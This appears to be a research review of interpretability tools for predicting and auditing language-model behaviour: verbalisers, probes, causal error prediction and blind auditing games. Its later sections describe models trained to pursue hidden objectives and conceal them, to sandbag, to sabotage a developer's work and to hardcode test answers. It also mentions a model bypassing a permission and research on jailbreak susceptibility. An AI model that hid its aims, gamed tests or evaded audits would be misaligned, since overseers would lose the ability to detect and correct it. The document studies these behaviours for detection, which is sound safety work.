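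This also explains the effect of depth. RelP's accuracy advantage was 2.2 points at depth 1, where the examples alone gave 94.4% accuracy. It grew to about 6.5 points at depths 2 and 3, then fell to 3.6 at depth 4, where accuracy with RelP was only 60.8%. But its advantage in naming fields rose from 6.1 points at depth 1 to 22.7 at depth 4. RelP found much of what mattered in the hardest rules, but GPT-5.1 couldn't use it to make good predictions.

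With three examples, RelP beat the examples alone by about ten points when explanations were absent or misleading. This gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

Some of RelP's gain may come from helping GPT-5.1 make better use of the examples. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that generated 200,000 candidate decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten examples and took a vote among the rest. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1% with no explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, almost matching RelP in the misleading case. The program had an unfair advantage because it was built to search for decision trees, but its scores show that GPT-5.1 didn't use all the useful information in the examples. RelP's advantage in naming fields is harder to explain this way, because the program scored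 68.0 on that measure with no explanations, about ten points below RelP.

The main experiment also differs from the comparison in the bound because GPT-5.1 saw either a tool's output or the model's explanation, never both. The results therefore show which source was better on its own, but not how much RelP would have added to the model's explanation.

### Why most of the tools did not help

The tools that failed mostly described what was in the input, whether or not it affected the decision. One model approved used cars and rejected new ones. For a used BMW, RelP gave its highest score to the car's condition, narrowly ahead of its price. The SAE method listed features described as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" and "references to legal or structured standards". Another version kept only features whose descriptions mentioned cars. Some of these concerned the car's condition,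 but others concerned BMWs or vehicle safety, and the output didn't show which ones mattered.

Zhong and colleagues measured this on the 80 car models that gave no explanation. For each tool, they calculated how much of the variation in its scores for the five two-valued fields they could explain by knowing which field was scored, and how much more by also knowing whether the model's rule used that field. They also accounted for the field's value, which had little effect.

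| Tool | Which field it is | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features, weighted towards rare ones | 33% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A version of the logit lens scored the word "brand" at about −10 whether or not the rule used the brand. Across all ten fields, RelP's scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for plain gradients. The logit lens and every SAE method scored about 0.50, no better than guessing.

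The SAE result depends partly on the descriptions of the features, because the researchers scored a field by counting or weighting the features whose descriptions mentioned it. A feature that tracked the decision but had a poor description would not have counted. But GPT-5.1 had to rely on the same descriptions, so the measurement matches how people would use the tool.

Zhong and colleagues then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, try to improve the method. The agent tested 78 variants in about 25 hours, for roughly $600. It started by combining gradients with the model's own explanation. Its final version combined RelP with a list of simple candidate rules and instructions to check the final rule against every example. This version reached 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone. The gains were about one percentage point on the other topics and on models with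 misleading explanations. The agent also tried SAE features, attention weights and probes, but discarded them all.

Most of the agent's improvements changed how GPT-5.1 received or used the information, so the results partly measure presentation. In one case, the rule depended on a car's drivetrain, horsepower and colour, and the tool correctly scored these three fields highest. But GPT-5.1 was told to start with a simple rule and wrote one that used only drivetrain and colour, and its predictions were 75% accurate.

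### How far the results generalise

Zhong and colleagues regard Pando as a favourable setting and argue that tools which fail there are unlikely to succeed in real audits. One of Pando's creators also writes, in *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, that the negative results deserve more trust than the positive ones. The gradient methods had an easy task because each field occupies its own few tokens. A real model's decision might depend on the tone of a request or on something the user only implied, and no particular token would represent either.

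However, the setup put some tools at a disadvantage. The SAEs and the circuit tracer used features learned from the original Gemma, and fine-tuning may have created computations that these features don't capture. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data did not help. The researchers didn't retrain the tools on the new models because of the cost, and because they worried that relevant training data would in effect give the SAEs extra examples. The result therefore applies to off-the-shelf tools, and it is less clear what tools fitted to each model could do. The circuit tracer also produced so much output that the researchers cut it to about 200,000 tokens.

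The size of RelP's advantage is uncertain even within the benchmark. It was 6.3 points for the original car models that gave no explanation, but 2.2 and 5.2 points for two new sets of these models that Zhong and colleagues trained on differently formatted text. The models are also small, and their rules are much tidier than any a model would learn from ordinary data.

Giving every method the same ten inputs makes the comparison fair, but investigators normally choose their own inputs. They could change one field at a time and see whether the answer flips, which might reveal a rule of depth 1 without any tool. They could also question the model at length. Pando allows the model only ten tokens, which makes asking it a fairly weak baseline for a model that can hold a conversation.

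### Do descriptions of activations add anything to the text?

Tools that describe activations in words have a similar problem. A model computes its activations from its input, so an accurate description of them could still contain only what anyone could learn by reading that input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information accessible from a model's internals but not through black-box access. It tests whether verbalisers, the language models that produce these descriptions, provide any.

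A common test gives the target model a text about, say, a country and asks the verbaliser for the country's currency. Li and colleagues ran six tests of this kind and gave an ordinary copy of the target model the text and the question without activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only copy and a verbaliser trained on LatentQA both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the text-only copy did better than either tool.

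The activations contain enough information to recover much of the text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method again averaged about 64%. A verbaliser could therefore pass these tests by reconstructing the text and answering from general knowledge.

To rule this out, the test has to use facts that only the target model was trained on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's attributes fitted their name, so people usually came from the country their name suggested. The LatentQA verbaliser identified the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before fine-tuning, this dropped to 3%. The verbaliser had apparently been relying on the names.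 When both the names and the attributes were invented, it got no answers right.

They also reversed the experiment by training the verbaliser, but not the target, on the biographies. The verbaliser then answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, but a verbaliser that reported only information from the target should have scored close to zero.

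These experiments used earlier verbalisers and models with about eight billion parameters. Activation oracles, which are trained on a wider range of questions, seem to do better. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), they can recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning put into a model, even when the input text doesn't mention them.

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, were less successful. They point out that much of an oracle's training is identifying words near an activation, so it can often answer by paraphrasing the nearby text, which they call text inversion. To control for this, they gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that either included all the necessary information or left some out. They picked 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and collected activations for the same words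 in both situations. The oracle gave the same classification both times in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing.

They did find some signs that the oracle was using information beyond the visible text. When they steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected a change before it appeared in the text. On 15 multiple-choice questions about why the model was changing its approach, the oracle scored 66%, while a language model given only the text of the same few tokens scored 47%, a difference of about three questions. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues later improved the training and released a set of tests in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), but they describe the gains in capability as marginal.

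The clearest evidence against pure text inversion comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes giving identical text to three such models, each a fine-tuned copy of the same original. The verbaliser, trained only on the original, produced a different answer for each copy, which the text alone can't explain. The method is a good control for other tools too, though a word that a model has been trained to hint at may be unusually easy to detect.

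*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) presents another kind of test, in which predictors see a description but not the source text. This test shows how much the description conveys, but a description that copied the text could also do well. A test of whether the description contains privileged information has to let the baseline read the text.

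### Better than asking, or better than reading

A description of a model's activations can reveal more than the model will say, yet contain only what a better reader could find in the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and essays by English learners. They asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings. They then repeated the questions with descriptions of its activations in place of the text. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

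This is what a tool needs to do to avoid the elicitation confounder, at least for these questions. However, Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the original text, was much more accurate than Qwen with the descriptions, so an auditor with access to Opus would have had little use for the tool. Some of the knowledge may not have come from Qwen, since another Claude model wrote the descriptions that the verbaliser initially learned to imitate. Bazzani and Mossing chose these attributes because Qwen was bad at reporting them, and they say the test would not suit a model as capable as Opus.

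They also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model gave a wrong answer. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the correct option, then one with the square on a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, another model used a description of its activations to judge whether the square had influenced the answer. To find out whether it had, they removed the square and asked Qwen the question again. Performance on this test stopped improving early in the verbaliser's training, and changes that helped on most of the other tests made no difference on this one. One possible reason is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

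In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much wider range of behaviour. They looked for odd responses to real prompts, edited the prompts and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 explanations. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

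A language model received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. On 1,294 of these predictions about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the autoencoder. Changing the number of tool calls or the prompts didn't improve the results.

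Part of the reason is that the tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three. The descriptions sometimes helped anyway, but in other cases they were misleading. For example, Gemma called a tool with the Twitch channel name "xqc", which it had copied from another tool's default settings. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the prediction was that the default setting didn't matter.

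Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Neither predicted itself better than the other model did. This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations are more useful than another model's. But the tasks were different, and earlier studies of privileged access also disagree.

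Anyone who can run the model could try each edit, so these predictions have no direct use. They stand in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The experiment excluded activation patching and steering because changing the model's internals would come close to running the edit. The behaviours were also mostly simple mistakes or odd choices, and tools might work better on more deliberate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader.

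Anthropic uses the same kinds of tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. For example, it might conclude from a model's activations that the model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues note that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it regarded doing so as illegitimate, and they consider activation readings only suggestive evidence for such claims. They add that most of these case studies don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, which makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

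## Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Predictions about a model are most useful for inputs unlike those already tested, because its past behaviour is a weaker guide there. These predictions are also the hardest to make, because models that behave identically on every familiar input can behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of each but in the wrong order, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. Some one-layer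 models followed neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They used this shortcut only on unfamiliar strings, so more testing on familiar ones would not have exposed it.

### Probes that learn a coincidence

A probe can learn a shortcut too. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of seven models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On held-out examples from the same datasets, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. On other datasets of harmful requests, accuracy fell sharply. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B went from 99.4% to 0.5%, classing nearly every harmful request as harmless.

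To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the surrounding wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the edited requests from one dataset as harmful. When they rephrased the same harmless content, the probe classified 96% correctly. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to a model, also usually exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar data.

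The models may still represent harm. If wording and harm always go together in the training data, a probe can learn either one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found evidence for this explanation in probes for truth. Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement, such as definitions, worked well on other kinds, such as ethical claims. But they had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together detected all of them, so the activations contained a general signal that the narrower probes had missed.

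Ying and colleagues accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. They used the angle between two probes' directions, weighted by how much the activations vary along each direction in the test data. Lee and colleagues suggest using similar geometric measures to forecast failures. But this one requires a probe already trained on the new kind of data, and training it takes labels that a forecaster doesn't have. The weighted angle is also mathematically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes its close link with performance less surprising.

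### Checking whether a known mechanism is still at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, first look at how a model answers familiar questions correctly. If it computes certain intermediate variables to do so, researchers can check whether it still computes them on unfamiliar questions. When it doesn't, its answer is less likely to be correct.

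In PriceTag, Huang and colleagues' price-range task, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds, such as whether a 5-dollar item costs between 2 and 8 dollars. The algorithm, which they took from earlier interpretability work, checks the price against each bound and answers yes only if it passes both checks. They collected questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, which they call the verified set, and used DAS to find the directions in its activations that encode the result of each check. These directions were in layers 8 to 12, at the position of the item's price in the prompt.

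They then replaced the dollar signs with lira signs. The arithmetic is the same, but Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. They aimed to pick out the wrong answers without any labelled examples in lira.

**Counterfactual simulation** does this with interchange interventions. Suppose the test question is whether an item priced at 4 lira costs between 6 and 9 lira, and Llama answers no. The researcher copies the activations that should hold the lower-bound check into a verified run where the correct answer was yes, such as the one about 5 dollars. If the lira run computed the check in the usual way, the dollar run now contains a failed check and its answer should change to no. If the answer stays yes, the usual mechanism may have failed on the lira question, so the original answer is suspect.

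A single transplant could succeed or fail because of some peculiarity of the verified question, so the researchers repeat it with several. The score for a test input $x$ is the share of runs that give the answer the algorithm implies:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[M_{V\leftarrow V(x)}(b_i) = H_{V\leftarrow v}(b_i)\right]$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_k$ are the verified inputs. $M_{V\leftarrow V(x)}(b_i)$ is the model's answer to $b_i$ after the transplant, and $H_{V\leftarrow v}(b_i)$ is the algorithm's answer with the variable set to $v$, its value for the test input. The formula in effect gives the IIA of one test input. Another version uses the model's probability for the algorithm's answer instead of counting matches.

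In **value probing**, the researcher trains a linear classifier on the same directions to predict the variable's value, using only verified inputs and no transplants. For PriceTag, the classifier learns a boundary between passed and failed checks. The score for a new question is the probability that the classifier assigns to the more likely value. A score of 0.98 means that the activation is far from the boundary, while 0.55 means that it is close, which is a warning that the model's answer may be wrong. Value probing takes less compute than counterfactual simulation, which needs an extra run of the model for every verified input. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be rare and expensive to collect.

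### Results on five tasks

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks and altered each task in two ways:

- **PriceTag:** they changed the currency or added typos.
- **Indirect object identification:** the model picks the name that a sentence doesn't repeat. They used Chinese names or rephrased the question.
- **RAVEL:** the model names the country a city is in. They changed the prompt's language or gave it unusual worked examples.
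- **MMLU:** the model answers multiple-choice exam questions. They labelled the options "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or added the option "The correct answer is A".
- **UnlearnHP:** the model has instructions to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and has to name the source of a passage from them. The correct response is to feign ignorance. They used longer passages or rephrased the question.

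Only the first two tasks had a well-understood mechanism. For each of the others, the researchers had a single variable: the country, the position of the chosen option, or whether to refuse. On an MMLU question about abstract algebra, the method therefore checks how the model selects an option, but not how it does the algebra.

One baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Another was an ordinary probe, trained at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be right. Using the last token is common and involves no causal analysis. The table shows AUCs on familiar inputs and on one altered version of each task, with the best result for any method that had several versions. Half the answers in every test set were wrong.

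| Task and alteration | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, lira | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| RAVEL, unusual examples | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
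| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |

The ordinary probe was the best of the four methods on prices in dollars but little better than guessing on prices in lira, so choosing a method by its score on familiar inputs would have been a mistake. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC on eight of the ten altered versions and raised the average by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Value probing was much less consistent.

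The size of the gain depends on the baseline used for comparison. The best single baseline averaged about 0.72 over the ten altered versions, but picking the best baseline for each version in hindsight would have averaged 0.80. Some of the gain also comes from knowing where to probe. Moving the ordinary probe to the location of the causal variable raised its AUC on Chinese names from 0.61 to 0.81, without any transplants.

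Another experiment on RAVEL varied how much the change reduced the model's accuracy. Each prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%. Confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted errors equally well, both with an AUC of 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the AUC dropped to 0.74 for confidence but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

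However, Huang and colleagues chose only fairly mild changes, which lowered accuracy but left the task's algorithm intact, so the mechanism they were checking for was always the right one.

### The same methods on code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on a more practical problem. Two models wrote programs and then judged with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each program was correct. The researchers used DAS to find the directions that controlled this verdict, then tried to predict when it was wrong. The table shows AUCs for programs in the training language and in a different one, averaged over Python, C++ and Java.

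| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B: same language | New language | gpt-oss-20b: same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen, value probing beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one. Both causal methods failed on Qwen when the researchers trained them on competition problems and tested them on practical tasks that call software libraries. Their AUCs were 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.55 for confidence.

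Even the successful predictions depended mostly on which problems were hard. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every trained method had an AUC of about 0.62 for Qwen's verdicts in a new language. They also tried to predict whether a program would pass its tests. In the familiar language, a probe given only the problem, before Qwen wrote any code, did as well as one given the program (0.89 in both cases). Such a signal could help a developer identify which problems need more testing, but is little help in choosing between two candidate programs.

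A likely reason for the weaker results is that nobody has identified the algorithm these models use to judge code. The only variable was the verdict, which leaves out the computation behind it. MMLU had the same limitation, and the gain there was also small.

### Does the predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. In their experiments, directions with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 1. Some directions in early layers had strong causal effects but still predicted errors poorly. The researchers suggest that the model easily computes the variables these directions encode, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For instance, Llama might read a price correctly and then compare it wrongly.

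On gpt-oss, Campos and colleagues found that transplants in some layers changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probing in those layers predicted errors in new languages no better than the same method with random directions. They recommend choosing layers by how well each predicts errors on held-out data rather than by IIA.

The parentheses experiment shows that a feature can also predict behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish the positions in a string where the nesting rule has been broken. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually followed the rule on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers removed these attention patterns by making attention uniform, models with one type of head followed the rule less, as expected, but models with the other, more common type followed it more. The more common type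 had therefore interfered with applying the rule, even though its presence was a good sign that a model had learned it.

This evidence comes from comparing hundreds of small models, only some of which had learned the nesting rule. Developers don't have hundreds of versions of a frontier model to compare. But Ying and colleagues found a similar split between detection and control within a single model. Although the general truth direction was best for detection across domains, steering along it slightly worsened the model's performance. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers.

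### Predicting failures from the outside

Huang and colleagues didn't compare their methods with asking the model about its answer. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) asked about 50 questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and used the probabilities of "yes" to train a linear predictor of whether the answer was correct. Sam, Finzi and Kolter trained the predictor on one question-answering dataset and tested it on another, then swapped them. For Llama-3-70B, its AUCs were 0.90 and 0.79, while a predictor that used the model's activations scored 0.49 and 0.50.

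A single question about the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.80 and 0.78, so it gave most of the benefit. The activation predictor was an ordinary one that read the last token. Sam and colleagues did not test counterfactual simulation, but their result makes follow-up questions an obvious baseline for it.

Other comparisons give conflicting results on when internals help. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy in predicting correctness from activations at the first token of an answer, and finds prompting poorly calibrated. Poorly calibrated probabilities don't match how often the model is right, but they can still rank answers well, and AUC measures only the ranking. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes beat output-based measures on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but only matched them on standard questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026)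 found that probes had no consistent advantage over confidence on six diffusion code models, which generate text by gradual refinement.

Long reasoning seems to make prediction harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict success from activations before a model started its answer. With gpt-oss-20b set to reason at length, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 on one measure and a non-linear probe had 0.76. But the non-linear probe was worse at predicting how often the model would succeed, so some of the information may not be available before the reasoning begins.

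*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) avoids correctness labels by measuring how sensitive an answer is to small changes in the activations. Wrong answers were more sensitive on average for every model and dataset, though the size of the effect varied. The method also requires no task algorithm, but its score indicates only that an answer is fragile, not which step failed.

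Researchers have also used both internal representations and outputs to predict the success of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicts its success on another when the two models have similar internal representations. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses only outputs, mapping about 80 models by how similarly they respond to a set of prompts. The models' positions on this map correlate with how often jailbreaks succeed against them, even when the prompts used to make the map are harmless.

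### What the predictions require

Counterfactual simulation works best when researchers know the task's algorithm, but they may not need the method in those cases. For example, a short program can check whether a price lies between two bounds, so researchers can find Llama's mistakes without inspecting its activations. The method would be more valuable on tasks like MMLU, where no program supplies the answers. However, it beat confidence by only 0.04 on MMLU with the extra option, and it did slightly worse than confidence on the familiar version.

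It also needs labelled examples. Huang and colleagues had to know which familiar answers were correct, and for a typical task they trained DAS on 10,000 pairs of examples, using the algorithm to determine the correct outcome of each swap. Researchers also give DAS a variable to look for, whereas SAEs are trained without one. This helps to explain why DAS did better than tools such as SAEs and activation oracles, which added little in Pando and in the tests with edited prompts. The two sets of results are compatible if activations contain useful information about errors that current tools rarely find without such guidance. However, the comparison is indirect because Huang and colleagues didn't test SAE features on their altered inputs.

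Their task is also narrower than what a safety team usually means by behaviour prediction. In counterfactual simulation, the researcher already has the model's answer and predicts only whether it is right. Someone who wants to know whether a coding agent will tamper with its own tests has no answer to check yet, and probably no verified tampering mechanism to look for.

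## Auditing models with planted behaviours

An audit tests whether a tool helps a safety team that doesn't know what is wrong with a model, and so can't choose in advance which outputs to predict. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it with a fixed set of tools. A tool has helped if the investigators succeed more often with it than without it.

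In a prediction test, the researchers choose the question and the inputs. The predictor in the loan example knew from the start that the task was to explain a loan decision. An auditor has to work out what to suspect, which prompts to try and which odd answers to follow up, so an audit measures how well the auditor can discover a behaviour. An audit is less demanding in another way, because an auditor who reports that a model flatters its users passes even without knowing how often it does so.

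### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known audit is a blind game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. Its objective was to give answers that reward models supposedly favour, whether or not users would want them. For example, it recommended bottled water too often. They also trained it to keep this objective secret.

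Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed. One successful method was to look at which SAE features were active, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the game among the results that make interpretability look promising. But the game can't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the teams that had them could also search the training data. Nobody can rerun it with the same people either, since they now know the answer.

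AI agents can start fresh each time, so Anthropic had them replay the game. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. The agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. Pooling findings from many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. This is better evidence that the tools mattered, but Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent. Anthropic warns that agents sometimes struggle where people wouldn't, so they may be a poor guide to which tools would help a human team.

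### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single model with 56, which have 14 hidden behaviours between them. These include defending the dignity of inanimate objects, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of teaching the model to hide it.

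To plant a behaviour by demonstration, they trained a model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displays it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Alternatively, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of these models then admitted the behaviour under questioning, which would have made the audits too easy. Models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore generated conversations in which the models confessed, and had another model rewrite the replies so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. Half of the final models were trained to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other half were trained with a method called KTO, which used the rewritten replies as good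 examples and the original confessions as bad ones. KTO worked better, and in the first release it cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the audited model and set that model's instructions, and it gets at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it names ten possible behaviours, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

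This scoring is generous, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Other blind games have included models without one. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, investigators looking for models that deliberately underperform on tests classified only one of five models correctly. They classified two of five correctly when they could also train the models.

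Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a better result with a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A researcher who reviewed automated test conversations correctly distinguished three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work from two that did not. The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of the three, because evidence from individual conversations was lost when thousands of them were summarised. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and the researcher caught them by reading transcripts, so the game gives little evidence about the value of white-box tools.

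### What each tool added

The most successful tools in AuditBench were black-box methods for getting a model to drop its usual role. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditing agent writes the first words of the model's reply. The agent could write its own prompts for these tools, or call a version in which another model generates 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results.

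| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three, agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On demonstration-trained models with SFT, the rate was about 34% with or without them. On the KTO models, agents with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than agents that could only chat.

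Over all 56 models, these effects roughly cancel out. But steering towards honesty did 13 points worse than chat alone, which implies that the other four white-box tools averaged about three points better. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the strongest, while SAEs and the logit lens added little.

The black-box tools' lead also depended on how the models were trained. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% of those with KTO. Its overall score of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% on demonstration-trained models. The synthetic documents are plain text, so the tool may work largely by getting the model to reproduce its training documents. A model that acquired a bad behaviour in some other way might have no such documents to reproduce.

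Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits for document-trained models with SFT, but only 22.2% for demonstration-trained models with KTO. In the latter group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some tools made a large difference on particular behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, because features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with generated prompts for prefilling or text completion. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. User sampling let the agent find that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, because the model wrote messages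 from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

Several tools did well when Sheshadri and colleagues scored their output directly, but didn't make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one direct test, a language model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. The judge could accept output that only pointed to the right topic.

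Clues are much easier to recognise when you already know the answer. One model hardcoded answers to test cases when it couldn't solve a programming problem. The SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are clearly relevant in hindsight, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Agents could misread black-box evidence in the same way. When summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, agents mistook this for sycophancy.

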